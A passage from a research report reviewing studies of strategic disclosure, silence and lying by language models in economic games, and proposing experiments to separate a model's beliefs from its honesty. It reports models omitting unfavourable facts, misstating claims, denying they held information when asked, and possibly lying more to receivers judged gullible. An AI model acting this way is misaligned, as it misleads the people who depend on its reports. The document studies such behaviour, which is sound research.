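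The models look least human in how they weigh harm to others. The shared-pool game can test this, but Matching Pennies can't, because whatever one player wins the other loses. With three players in the shared-pool game, keeping a promise to contribute one token leaves the player half a token worse off and gives the other two a full token between them. The trade was fairly similar in Charness and Dufwenberg's game, where keeping a promise cost $4 and gave the partner $10 on average. About four-fifths of the people who had promised accepted this trade, while GPT-5 rejected the shared-pool version essentially every time. However, GPT-5's prompt set its goal as maximising its final payout, whereas the human subjects could decide for themselves how much the money mattered. Some of the model's apparent indifference to others may therefore just be the result of following that instruction.

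## Testing disclosure and silence

When a player breaks a promise, researchers can check what the player said, but in verifiable disclosure a sender with bad news to hide says nothing, so researchers have to infer the reason for the silence.

### What a faithful sender would do

In Jin and colleagues' game, a sender with secret number *s* gains by reporting it whenever *s* is higher than *g*, the receiver's guess when the sender stays silent. When people played without feedback, *g* averaged about 2.24. We can compare their play with three simple strategies.

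| Secret number | People reported it | Equilibrium | Best response to a guess of 2.24 | Complete openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | over 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | over 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 44.5% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 11.0% | any rate | 0% | 100% |

All three strategies report the high numbers, as people mostly do, so a model's disclosure of 4s and 5s does very little to show which of them it resembles. The 1s and 2s are a better test. A model that reports every 1 is far more open than people are, and one that reports every 2 but no 1s has probably worked out the equilibrium or recalled it.

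A faithful simulation also has to respond to *g*. People reported more of their 2s after feedback had made receivers warier of silence. A model that withholds the same share regardless of what it expects from the receiver would match one column of the human results without reproducing why people withheld that share.

No published study appears to have run this game with a language model as the sender, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from games that also involve lies, fees or several players.

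### Sellers and applicants who choose what to mention

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces MIXTALK, a game in which only some claims can be checked. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a used car, a job applicant or an insurance claim, each scored from 0 to 4. It chooses which facts to state, pays a fee for each, and adds a short note. Only half of the facts can be checked, and the receiver has a limited number of checks and pays for each one. It then estimates the score of every fact, including those the sender left out.

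The sender earns more when the estimate is accurate for some facts, and when it is high for others. If a fully reliable check contradicts a claim, the sender earns nothing from persuasion in that game.

Five models played each other in both roles, with 90 games per pairing at each size. In the table, omission is the share of facts the sender left out, weighted by importance. The other two columns measure how far the stated values were from the truth, with the same weights.

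| Sender | Omission, 12 facts | Omission, 24 facts | Misstatement of checkable facts, 12 facts | Misstatement of uncheckable facts, 12 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With 12 facts, Grok and Kimi stated nearly all of them but misstated many in their own favour, while GPT-4.1-mini left out half and misstated none. With 24 facts, every model left out at least half.

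It is harder to say whether they were hiding bad news, because the fee gives them another reason to keep quiet. Suppose Jin and colleagues' game charged senders a fee for reporting their number, equivalent to lowering the receiver's guess by 0.6. If senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, a receiver who knows this guesses 1.5. A sender with a 2 would get only 1.4 by reporting it (2 minus 0.6), which is less than 1.5, so they stay silent even though nobody in the game is naive. With the fee, withholding a 2 no longer indicates that the sender expects a gullible receiver.

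The prompt is a bigger problem because it tells senders that they "must engage in persuasive communication" and to give plausible real-world reasons for whatever they omit, such as privacy or a document that hasn't arrived yet. So MIXTALK is better evidence that models can withhold information selectively when asked than that they do so without being asked.

Mahmud and colleagues also ran a version closer to verifiable disclosure, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. The receiver automatically saw the true value of any fact the sender mentioned, so lying was pointless. Grok mostly stopped making things up and left out the unfavourable facts instead. In a cheap talk version, with no checks or fees, Grok's misstatements rose sharply. This roughly matches the human pattern, but it comes from one pair of models, and the result doesn't show how bad a fact has to be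 before the sender leaves it out, which is where people depart from the theory.

### When lying is an option too

A seller in an ordinary negotiation can keep quiet about its costs or lie about them. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle with copies of themselves over goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. Each side had a limit, the worst price it would accept. In the version relevant here, the seller knew both limits, while the buyer knew its own limit and only a range for the seller's. The two sides exchanged offers and messages for up to six rounds and traded once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price.

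GPT-5.2 then rated the seller's honesty from 0 to 4. A 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, and 2 means withholding information without lying. Higher scores mean the seller volunteered information. Over 80 negotiations per model, informed sellers averaged between 1.04 (Claude Opus 4.7) and 1.25 (Qwen3.5-9B).

A seller that kept its limit to itself would have scored 2, so these sellers usually did more than stay silent, though they rarely lied outright. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller, whose limit was $1.29, offered the goods at $1.95 and called that a fair price. Many shopkeepers would say the same, and the study had no human sellers, so we can't tell whether a score of 1.1 is worse than normal for people.

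It didn't help the sellers much either. They captured 28% to 42% of the gains from trade, compared with 43% to 50% when both sides knew everything.

The ratings may also reflect more than what the sellers said. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-8B to maximise its bargaining profit, and its honesty rating as a seller fell by up to 0.72 points. When they trained it in both roles at once, its seller rating also fell, although its messages stayed as bland as before while its offers became harsher. The judge probably gave some sellers lower honesty ratings because of their prices.

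No seller in this study could prove its limit, so a buyer had little reason to treat silence as an admission. The results suggest that models with something to hide don't rely on silence alone when they can also mislead. The results are weaker evidence of what models do when silence is the only way to hide information.

### Having to say something

Other models give away far too much. The clearest case comes from The Chameleon, a party game that Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) used in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* Three players know a secret word from a list of 16, and the fourth, the chameleon, knows only the list. Each player says one word, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The informed players win only if the vote catches the chameleon and the chameleon then fails to guess the secret word, so they have to recognise one another by hints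 that the chameleon can't use.

Each model played 100 games in which all four players were copies of it. The informed players won between 0% of games (GPT-5) and 11% (Qwen3 32B). They could have won 23% by ignoring the secret, giving uninformative words and voting for the first speaker. This would catch the chameleon a quarter of the time, and the chameleon would then guess the secret wrong 15 times in 16.

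GPT-5's informed players caught the chameleon in 64% of games, but the chameleon then guessed the secret word every time. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 playing the chameleon could name the secret word about 85% of the time after reading just one informed player's word.

Telling the models to be cryptic raised the informed players' win rate only from 6% to 7% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 11% to 13% for Qwen3. Directly adjusting the models' internal activations towards concealment raised it to 11% and 18%, still below 23%. Karabag and colleagues think the models believe they are striking a balance and underestimate how much others can infer from a word.

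If that is right, a model that says "trunk" when the secret word is "elephant" is failing to be vague rather than choosing to be honest with the chameleon. The rules also require every player to speak, so the game can't show what the models would do if they could pass.

### Silence that nobody records

*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, describes a simulation in which GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources for a settlement. The agents could write to each other freely and pass whenever they liked. Each had a goal written as a story, and the prompts didn't mention deception or strategy. The researchers collected 6,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round.

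Oddly, agents with fully aligned goals sent the largest share of deceptive messages, at 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for agents with competing goals and 19.31% for a mixture of the two. From these figures alone, a reader would conclude that competition makes agents more honest.

The competitive agents had largely stopped talking and were hoarding resources. Suppose one agent sends ten messages, three of them false, while another finds eight supplies of food, mentions none of them, and sends two true messages about the weather. The first agent's rate of false messages is 30% and the second's is 0%. This rate counts only messages that were sent, so the agent that hides the most can appear the most honest.

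Shi and colleagues therefore examined the agents' private plans. Among competitive agents, rounds with planned deception outnumbered rounds with impulsive deception by about four to one, while among aligned agents, impulsive deception was more common. Depending on the agents' goals, between 61% and 93% of the planned rounds contained no deceptive message, because the agents planned to withhold information instead. These results come from a single model and assume that the written plans are a fair guide to why the agents withheld information.

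In a master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception*, Shi (2026) reviewed 50 benchmarks of deception by language models and found that they concentrate on fabrication and rarely cover omission.

Counting silences is not enough, however, because a model can leave something out by accident. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game, only 14% of the messages that models sent while building a nuclear silo mentioned anything nuclear, and 36% were placid remarks, such as ones about peaceful development. The researchers caution that a model busy with its moves may have skipped a message because the rules made it optional. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) measures withholding by how many more words an agent writes in its private notes than in its public message. A prompt to act strategically widened that gap by less than one word. But word counts are an unreliable measure of withholding,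 because one missing word can hide the only fact that matters, while forty missing words may be padding. Logging what each agent knows and checking which items it passes on is a better test.

This report's working definition of deception excludes silence alone, because nothing false has been communicated. Shi and colleagues use a broader definition, which matters when we compare rates across studies. Silence still leaves the person who needed the information without it, whichever definition is used.

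### When the others know that someone is informed

People disclose more when silence would look bad. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this in models. Four players choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and anyone who chooses the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One player knows which room is bad. In the basic version, the others don't know that anyone has this information.

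A player alone in a food room earns 2 points, two who share one earn 1 each, and three or more earn nothing. If one player walks into the death room, the other three can each take a food room and earn 2. If nobody does, four players must share three food rooms, and at best two of them earn 2 and two earn 1. The informed player therefore has a modest reason to let somebody else walk into the death room.

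Eight recent models each played the informed role 49 times against a mixture of the others. Casey and colleagues classified 73% of these runs as deceptive, but their category combines quite different behaviour. In 69% of its runs, Grok 4.6 stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent another player to the death room. Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another player in 90% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra openly named it in 78%.

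The researchers then told all four players that one of them had the information, without saying which one. The share of deceptive runs fell sharply for six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. It stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. The number of runs with outright false statements rose from one to 42, and in 39 of those the informed player denied having the information when asked. Grok accounted for 28 of the 42.

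By contrast, telling the informed player that the death room was permanently fatal substantially affected only one model, Claude Opus 5, which fell to 76%. Being open to suspicion affected these models much more than the stated harm to others.

This points in the same direction as the human results, but the mechanism may differ. Casey and colleagues suspect that the models disclosed because the other players kept asking who knew. Receivers in Jin and colleagues' game couldn't ask questions and could only draw conclusions from a blank message. The basic version of Four Bridges also has no real human counterpart, since Jin and colleagues' receivers always knew that the sender had seen the number. In addition, the prompt told the informed player that its knowledge was secret and that it should maximise its score, which some models may have read as an order to keep quiet.

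### Does over-revealing stop where silence is allowed?

The advisers in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' game and the informed players in The Chameleon revealed far more than theory recommends. The senders in MIXTALK, the competitive gatherers and most of the informed players in Four Bridges withheld a good deal of information. The obvious difference is that the first two games required a message, while the other three allowed players to leave information out.

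Models probably mostly stop over-revealing when they can stay silent. A speaker can simply decide to leave a fact out, but to be usefully vague it has to estimate how a listener will interpret each possible hint. A model could be poor at vagueness but capable of omission, and it would then appear open in the adviser game only because the rules required it to send something.

This is still a guess, because no model played all five games and the games differ in many other ways. The adviser had nothing to gain from being vague if the receiver could correct for the adviser's bias, whereas withholding information was profitable, or at least saved a fee, in some of the other games. GPT-5.6 Terra usually disclosed even when nobody knew it was informed, so the models may not all share a single tendency.

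### The experiment that would settle it

No study has yet run Jin and colleagues' game with a model as the sender. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulate a court that learns the evidence bit by bit, but the prosecution follows a fixed script for what to reveal and when. They also trained small models as persuaders, but scored them by how much the models changed a decision-maker's beliefs, which doesn't measure whether a model withholds bad news as people do.

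A basic test would give the model the instructions that the Harvard subjects read, show it a number from 1 to 5, and have it choose between reporting the number and leaving the message blank. The prompt should list both options explicitly, in random order, so that a blank message can't be an oversight. With 400 runs for each number, the margin of error on a rate like the human 44.5% is about 5 percentage points. The researcher should run the test both with the model playing as itself and with the model predicting what a human sender would do, since the two may well give different answers.

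To test whether withholding depends on the receiver, the prompt could state receivers' average guess after silence. A sender who wants high guesses should report every number above that average, which means reporting from 2 upwards if it is 1.2, from 3 if it is 2.3, and from 4 if it is 3.2. If a model's cut-off moves in this way, it is withholding for the same reason people seem to. A second set of runs could omit the average and show receivers the true number after each round, as Jin and colleagues did, to test whether the model also learns to report its 2s.

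The experiment should include a control in which the sender earns the same whatever the receiver guesses. Blanks in the control come from habit or error, so only blanks above that rate are evidence of strategic silence. Some runs should use an unfamiliar range, such as 23 to 29, because unravelling is a textbook example and a model may recite the textbook answer when the numbers are small.

The last addition would test the guess about over-revealing. In one set of runs, the model must send a number, true or false. In another, it may also send nothing. If a model truthfully reports its 1s in the first set but sends nothing when it has a 1 in the second, its honesty about bad news depended on being unable to stay silent.

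## Finding out what the model assumes about the other player

A sender with bad news has to guess how the receiver will interpret silence, and a sender considering a lie has to guess whether the receiver will believe it. A sender who expects not to be believed has no reason to lie. So we need to know what a model assumed the other player would do before we call it honest for telling the truth, or call its rate of lying humanlike.

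### What a true message leaves open

In the mildest version of Gneezy's game, a lie earns the sender 5 + *q* on average and the truth earns 6 − *q*, where *q* is the probability that the receiver follows the message. The difference is 2*q* − 1, so lying earns more than telling the truth only when *q* is above one half.

Suppose a sender who cares only about money expects 78% of receivers to follow the message. A lie earns 5.78 and the truth 5.22, so this sender lies. A second, equally selfish sender expects only 30% to follow. A lie then earns 5.30 and the truth 5.70, so the second sender tells the truth.

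A third sender expects 78% to follow, like the first, but has a lying cost *c* of 0.70. Lying would gain 0.56, which is less than *c*, so the third sender also tells the truth. In general, a sender lies only if 2*q* − 1 is greater than *c*, that is, if *q* is greater than (1 + *c*)/2.

The second and third senders send the same true message, though one would lie to anyone gullible enough and the other gave up money to avoid lying. So a true message by itself reveals neither the sender's belief nor their lying cost. But if the sender wants the money, a false message shows that they expect more than half of receivers to follow it and that their lying cost is below 1, the most a lie can gain.

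Raising the stakes doesn't solve the problem. In the version where B pays the sender 15, the lie is worth 10(2*q* − 1) more than the truth. The first sender now gains 5.60 by lying, and the second gains 4 by telling the truth. A distrustful sender has more reason than before to tell the truth, and could easily be mistaken for someone who stays honest despite temptation.

Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra Garcia acknowledge this as a problem with the sender-receiver game, and cite Sutter's evidence that it matters in practice.

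### People who tell the truth and expect disbelief

Sutter ran all three of Gneezy's versions in euros, with 285 pairs of participants. After choosing a message, each sender said which option they expected the receiver to pick. The table sorts the senders by their message and by whether they expected the receiver to follow it.

| Sender's message and expectation | Sender gains €1, receiver loses €1 | Sender gains €1, receiver loses €10 | Sender gains €10, receiver loses €10 |
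|---|---|---|---|
| True, expects to be believed | 31% | 36% | 9% |
| True, expects disbelief | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| False, expects to be believed | 41% | 33% | 56% |
| False, expects disbelief | 2% | 2% | 3% |

In the last column, 41% of senders told the truth, but only 9% told it and expected the receiver to act on it.

Sutter also estimated *q* directly by asking how many receivers out of 100 would follow a message. Truth-tellers who expected disbelief estimated *q* at about one third on average. At that value in the first version, telling the truth earns 5.67 and lying earns 5.33, so their choice made sense for someone who wanted money. But they were mistaken about the receivers, 67% of whom followed the message in that version.

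Senders answered these questions after choosing their message and earned nothing for accuracy, so some may have changed their stated expectation to fit the message. The filmed teams are better evidence. Of the 37 teams that sent the true message but expected the receivers to pick B, 34 argued on film that the truth would earn them more because the receivers would do the opposite, and the other three wanted to avoid lying. The teams' messages made them look more honest than individuals, with lying rates of 23% to 25%, but about the same share of teams as individuals expected to end up with B.

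Some of the teams noticed that this reasoning has no end. If the receivers expect a true message because the senders expect disbelief, the receivers should believe it, and then the senders should lie. Every team that discussed this sent the true message.

A model's written reasoning is the nearest equivalent to those films, but it is weaker evidence. The members of Sutter's teams had to persuade one another in order to reach a decision, so the arguments they voiced probably affected it. A model's explanation can leave out what produced its message.

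### Counting the steps

Level-k reasoning describes where people stop in such a chain. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other player at all, and each higher level best-responds to the one below. The level at which someone stops depends on how many steps they can work out and how many they think the other player will take. A brilliant player who believes everyone else is at level 1 should play at level 2.

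In the two-option game, a level-0 sender tells the truth and a trusting receiver follows the message. The sender at the next level lies, the receiver at the next level does the opposite of the message, and the sender one level above that tells the truth again. As Sutter points out, levels two steps apart produce the same behaviour, so we can't infer from the message which of them the sender has reached.

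The adviser game is more revealing because the message is a number. The sender wants the receiver's action to equal *ω* + *b*, the state plus the bias. If the receiver believes every message and acts on the number in it, the sender's best message is *ω* + *b*. If the receiver has learned to subtract the bias, the best message is *ω* + 2*b*. With a state of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12, the two messages are 0.62 and 0.74.

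The advisers that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly reported the state plus the bias, as if the receiver would take the number at face value. We can't conclude that they expected this, because they may have been stating the action they wanted, which requires no belief about the receiver. An easy test is to tell the model that the receiver subtracts 0.12 from every message. If the model previously reported 0.62 and best-responds to its beliefs, it should now report 0.74. If it still reports 0.62, it isn't using what it knows about the receiver.

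### Do models think people are too rational?

One early claim was that models overestimate how rational people are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) made this claim in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, first posted in 2024. They took 9,831 choices between gambles from an existing dataset. A typical choice was between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, what a person would choose.

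When the models reasoned step by step, they mostly predicted that people would take the gamble with the higher average payout. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with this rule at 0.94, while people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. When GPT-4o made the choices itself as a simulated participant, the correlation was still 0.90. Part of the gap between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices comes from the scoring. GPT-4o gave a single answer to each problem, but the human figure is the share of people who chose each gamble, and a share such as 60% can't exactly match a yes-or-no rule. Still, GPT-4o's predictions correlated with people's choices at only 0.61, so the models did mispredict what people would choose.

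The result depended on the prompt. When the models answered without reasoning first, their predictions matched neither people nor the rule very well, and GPT-4 Turbo's sometimes seemed entirely unaffected by the probabilities.

Liu and colleagues also found that people make a similar mistake about each other. In a second task, people and models inferred someone's preferences from that person's choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97, and both were consistent with assuming that the chooser was rational. If human senders also overestimate how rational receivers are, a faithful simulated sender should make the same error. In the games discussed here, however, human senders judged receivers well on average. Sutter's senders expected 70% of receivers to follow their message, and 72% did. Jin and colleagues' senders also predicted receivers' guesses accurately.

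A rational receiver's response to a lie is also unclear. In Gneezy's game, the receiver doesn't know that the players' interests conflict, so a rational one may well trust the message. A rational receiver who knew about the conflict would follow the message half the time in equilibrium. A model that assumes the receiver is rational could therefore expect *q* to be close to one or to be one half, and it has a reason to lie only in the first case.

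### A mechanism that rewards truth among truth-tellers

The idea that models assume rationality was soon used to explain honesty. *Reproducing the “Flip a Coin or Vote” experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o* (Hutschemaekers, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft, repeated a laboratory experiment by Hoffmann and Renes with the two OpenAI models. Groups of three decide whether to carry out a public project that some members may value positively and others negatively. They first choose a decision rule, such as majority voting or a coin flip, and then apply it. Under one of the rules, each player states how much the project is worth to them. GPT-4o consistently stated its true valuation, while the human participants lied more often.

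That rule is named after the economists Arrow, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. In its standard form, the project goes ahead if the stated valuations add up to more than zero. Each player also receives a payment equal to the expected benefit that their statement brings to the others. The calculation assumes that the others state their true valuations. The others fund the payment, and a player's contribution to other people's payments doesn't depend on that player's own statement.

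A simplified case with only one other player shows why this rewards the truth. Suppose the project is worth 4 to you, and the other player's valuation is equally likely to be any number from −10 to 10. If you state *r* and the other player is truthful, the project goes ahead with probability (10 + *r*)/20, and your payment is (100 − *r*²)/40. Your expected earnings, leaving aside the contribution you can't affect, are

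4(10 + *r*)/20 + (100 − *r*²)/40,

which is highest at *r* = 4. The truth earns 4.90, while stating 2 earns 4.80.

Now suppose the other player always states double their true valuation. The project goes ahead with probability (20 + *r*)/40, but the rule still calculates the payment as if the other player were truthful. Stating 4 now earns 4.50 and stating 2 earns 4.60, so you do better by understating, even though telling the truth is the best reply to a truthful player.

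Hutschemaekers cites Liu and colleagues to suggest that GPT-4o told the truth because it assumed the other players were rational, and suggests that people lied because they expected others to lie. This is possible, since a player who expects everyone to follow the truthful equilibrium should state the true valuation. But a model whose training made it unlikely to say false things would do the same, whatever it assumed about the other players. So would a model that copied the figure it had been given because the instructions asked for its valuation.

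His variations included reworded instructions, assigned traits and different sampling settings, but none tested whether GPT-4o would still state 4 if told that the others exaggerated. Understating its valuation in that case would support the belief explanation, while telling the truth and passing up the extra money would make trained honesty or copying more likely. It would also help to use a game in which truth is never the most profitable choice, because in this one the honest choice can also be the self-interested one.

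GPT-3.5 matched the human participants better in this part of the experiment, but it made mistakes about the rules and in calculating payoffs. Its false valuations may have been mistakes too, which would make the resemblance to people a coincidence.

### Guessing what others will guess

Economists study beliefs about other players with a simpler game, called the beauty contest or the guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is 50, so level-1 players pick 33.3, level-2 players pick 22.2 and level-3 players pick 14.8. In equilibrium, everyone picks zero. Players send no messages, so they can't lie, but each choice gives some evidence of what a player expects the others to do.

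A low number can mean that a player has reasoned further or that they expect others to. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k, players expect a mixture of all the lower types instead of just the one below (Kader and Lee, 2025, *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*). Suppose a player at step 2 expects 40% of the others to choose at random and 60% to be at step 1. That player expects an average of 40 and picks 26.7, whereas a level-2 player, who has taken the same number of steps but expects all the others to be at step 1, picks 22.2.

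Kader and Lee tested three standard models, including GPT-4, and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, asking each for 100 answers in a game with 11 players. In a preliminary check, all six understood the rules and could find a best response when told what everyone else had chosen. But the reasoning models still played, on average, at least one or two levels deeper than the standard ones. Across this game and two others, including the 11–20 money request game, standard models reasoned less deeply than typical human subjects, while reasoning models often reasoned more deeply.

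In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) describe particular opponents to the model and compare its choices with those of real people. They recreated 16 set-ups from earlier human experiments and collected 50 answers per set-up from each of five models. In two of these set-ups, 18 players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and the two differ only in how the players are described. The table also gives the best reply to the human average, calculated from the rules.

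| Who chose | Opponents are first-year economics students | Opponents are a game theory conference audience |
|---|---|---|
| The people themselves | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Best reply to those people | 19.2 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9 | 0.7 |

All five models chose lower numbers against the conference audience, as a player who adapts to opponents should. All five also chose lower numbers than the students did. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do.

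A sender or a guesser can have accurate beliefs about people without behaving like them. A model imitating a student should guess about 29, while one trying to beat real students should guess about 19. GPT-4o guessed 26.1, which is the best reply to opponents who average about 40, so if it was trying to win, it underestimated these students' reasoning. On the same assumption, Llama's guess of 15.9 implies that it expected an average of about 24 and overestimated their reasoning. Its guess of 0.7 against the conference audience implies a far larger overestimate.

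These beliefs are harder to interpret because the prompt described the model as having "the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence, education" as its opponents. A model told to be a student playing students may pick a higher number because it expects weaker play from the others or because it is acting as a weaker player itself. Varying the opponents while keeping the model's own description fixed would separate these explanations.

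Results from the two-player game are another reason not to infer beliefs directly from choices. Zero can't lose in that game, because two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number. If the choices are 0 and 60, the target is 20, and zero wins. A player who understands this can choose zero without any belief about the opponent. But against a student, the five models' average choices ranged from 18.7 to 26.0. At least some of their choices in the larger games may therefore come from the familiar sequence 50, 33, 22 instead of reasoning about these particular opponents.

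We can't use a model's depth of reasoning in this game to predict how often it will lie. More steps of reasoning move the guess steadily towards zero, but in Gneezy's game each additional step by the sender switches the message between true and false.

### What people expect of models

People have beliefs about models, too. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player guessing game for money, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The students picked 29 on average against each other and 23 against the models, and the share who picked zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

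Eleven students picked zero against the models, and six of them explained that the models could reason their way to zero. More surprisingly, four said they expected the models to cooperate, since players who pick the same number share the prize.

Both models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, actually picked 50. Overestimating them didn't hurt the students, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who pick 50. Players can therefore win a game with badly mistaken beliefs, so their earnings are a poor guide to whether they understood their opponents.

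The size of the effect is uncertain. The students always played the models after playing each other, so they may have picked lower numbers against the models because they had thought about the game for longer. In one of the four sessions, the game against humans came before everything else. When Barak and Costa-Gomes excluded that session, the difference in averages fell from 6 to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant.

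A researcher who compares a model with people should check whom the people thought they were facing. Almost all the human benchmarks for lying come from games between people. If people play differently against machines, a model that identifies its opponent as another model isn't in the same situation as the human subjects.

### Changing only the label

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to play the guessing game against opponents described as humans, other AI models, or AI models "like you", 50 times for each description. Almost nothing else in the setup changed. For 21 of the models, the typical choice was 20 against humans and zero against AIs. Twelve of those 21 typically picked zero against both kinds of AI opponent.

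The other seven models didn't show this pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked 50 regardless of the description, as it did in Barak and Costa-Gomes' experiment, and GPT-4.1 nano always picked zero.

Kim's reading of the difference between opponents as a sign of self-awareness is generous. The large difference is between humans and AIs, and a model could produce it by knowing that people usually pick numbers well above zero and that computers are good at mathematics. Self-awareness in Kim's sense would have to show in the difference between other AIs and AIs "like you", which averaged only 1.15 points, partly because many models were already at zero. The prompt wording is also uncertain, because Kim's printed prompts say "AI models" but the results section describes the opponents as "advanced AI models". The word "advanced" would itself suggest that the opponents reason well.

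The finding matters for research on lying because a single word in the prompt can change how a model plays. Suppose a model that maximizes its earnings predicts that 78% of human receivers will follow its messages, but only 30% of AI receivers will. As in the worked example, it will lie to the humans and tell the truth to the AIs. An experimenter who tested it only on AI receivers would never see it lie. The guessing game can't show whether this actually happens, but it gives us good reason to check.

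### Why asking isn't enough

The obvious way to learn what a model expects the other player to do is to ask it. Barak and Costa-Gomes did this carefully with students. Each student received 17 tokens, one for every other participant in the session, and distributed them over 20 ranges of numbers to show how many people they expected to choose a number in each range. This method recorded a whole distribution instead of a single guess, and let the researchers check whether a student's own choice was consistent with the stated belief.

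A model may contain information that it does not report. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss in repeated two-player games, a form of poker and The Chameleon. In the repeated games, the opponent followed a fixed strategy that the model had to infer from past rounds. The researchers asked the models about hidden facts such as this strategy, and trained probes, simple statistical programs that estimate the same facts from the numbers inside the network.

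In four of the five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where Sobotka and colleagues had to use a cruder kind of probe.

The models would also have earned more in about 95% of games if they had chosen the best action for the belief that the probe found. Putting that belief into the prompt didn't consistently help. Some of the models' errors came from a bias toward particular letters used to label the actions.

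A probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the model uses it to choose a message. A stated belief also can't fully explain the choice. If a model predicts that 80% of receivers will follow its message and then sends the true one, it may be giving up money to avoid lying, or it may not have used its prediction when choosing.

### A procedure for separating belief from honesty

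The most reliable approach is to ask the model what it expects, set the other player's behaviour, and then vary how the prompt describes that player. Gneezy's game is convenient for this because its payoffs give an exact prediction at each step.

A researcher can elicit the model's belief by asking Sutter's question of how many out of 100 receivers would follow the message. The question should come before the model's choice in some runs, after it in others, and not at all in the rest. If asking first changes the lying rate, the question has prompted strategic thinking that the model wouldn't otherwise have done. The researcher can also compare the model's answers with those of Sutter's senders, who expected 70% of receivers to follow. A model that lies as often as people but expects only 20% of receivers to follow has matched the human rate for a different reason.

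The prompt should next fix the receiver's behaviour by stating *q*, the probability that the receiver follows the message. It could say that a computer program will choose with this probability on behalf of a person, who receives the payment. If no person stood to lose, the model might lie for that reason alone. The researcher then repeats the game with different values of *q*. Four kinds of sender that would each look simply honest or dishonest at a single value give four different patterns across several values.

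| Sender | *q* = 0.30 | *q* = 0.60 | *q* = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only money | Truth | Lie | Lie |
| Wants money but has a lying cost of 0.30 | Truth | Truth | Lie |
| Never lies | Truth | Truth | Truth |
| Wants the receiver to earn more and doesn't mind lying | Lie | Truth | Truth |

The *q* at which a model starts to lie gives an estimate of its lying cost. If it starts at 0.65, the estimated cost is 2 × 0.65 − 1, or 0.30. No lie can gain more than 1 at these stakes, so a sender with a lying cost of 2 would look the same as one that never lies at any stakes. The version with a gain of 10 can distinguish the two.

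Researchers can also base the fixed opponent on human data. *BehaviorBench* (2026) has models play the guessing game against choices that people made on MobLab, a platform for economic games. A deception game could use the recorded choices of human receivers in the same way. The model's task would be realistic, and the researcher would still know exactly how often a lie would have worked.

Finally, the researcher changes only the description of the receiver, who could be a first-year student, a game theorist, an AI model or a copy of the sender. The stated probability stays the same, and the model's own description should too, to avoid the confusion in Alekseenko and colleagues' prompt. The researcher then repeats these runs without stating the probability.

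Suppose a prompt describes the receiver as either a student or a game theorist. When the prompt doesn't give the probability that the receiver will trust the message, the model lies to students in 60% of runs and to game theorists in 10%. When the prompt sets that probability at 0.70, the model lies to both in 40% of runs. The description probably changed how much trust the model expected. If the model still lies more to students when the probability is the same, expected trust can't be the whole explanation, provided the model uses the stated probability. The model may give more weight to the interests of one kind of receiver, or the description may have changed the role it is playing.

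## Simulating the person who may be lied to

A researcher studying only the sender can state in the prompt how often the receiver will follow a message. But in many simulations a language model also plays the receiver, and then that rate depends on how readily the model treats a message as true.

### People are fairly trusting and poor at spotting lies

Bond and DePaulo combined more than 200 studies in which people judged whether statements were true. According to *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*, which summarises the results, people without special training were right 54% of the time, slightly better than chance. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they judged about 57% of all statements to be true. Psychologists call this tendency to believe statements truth bias, and measure it as the share of statements a person judges true.

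Truth bias does little harm when lies are rare. If only one statement in ten is a lie, someone who recognises 61% of truths and 47% of lies judges about 60% of statements correctly.

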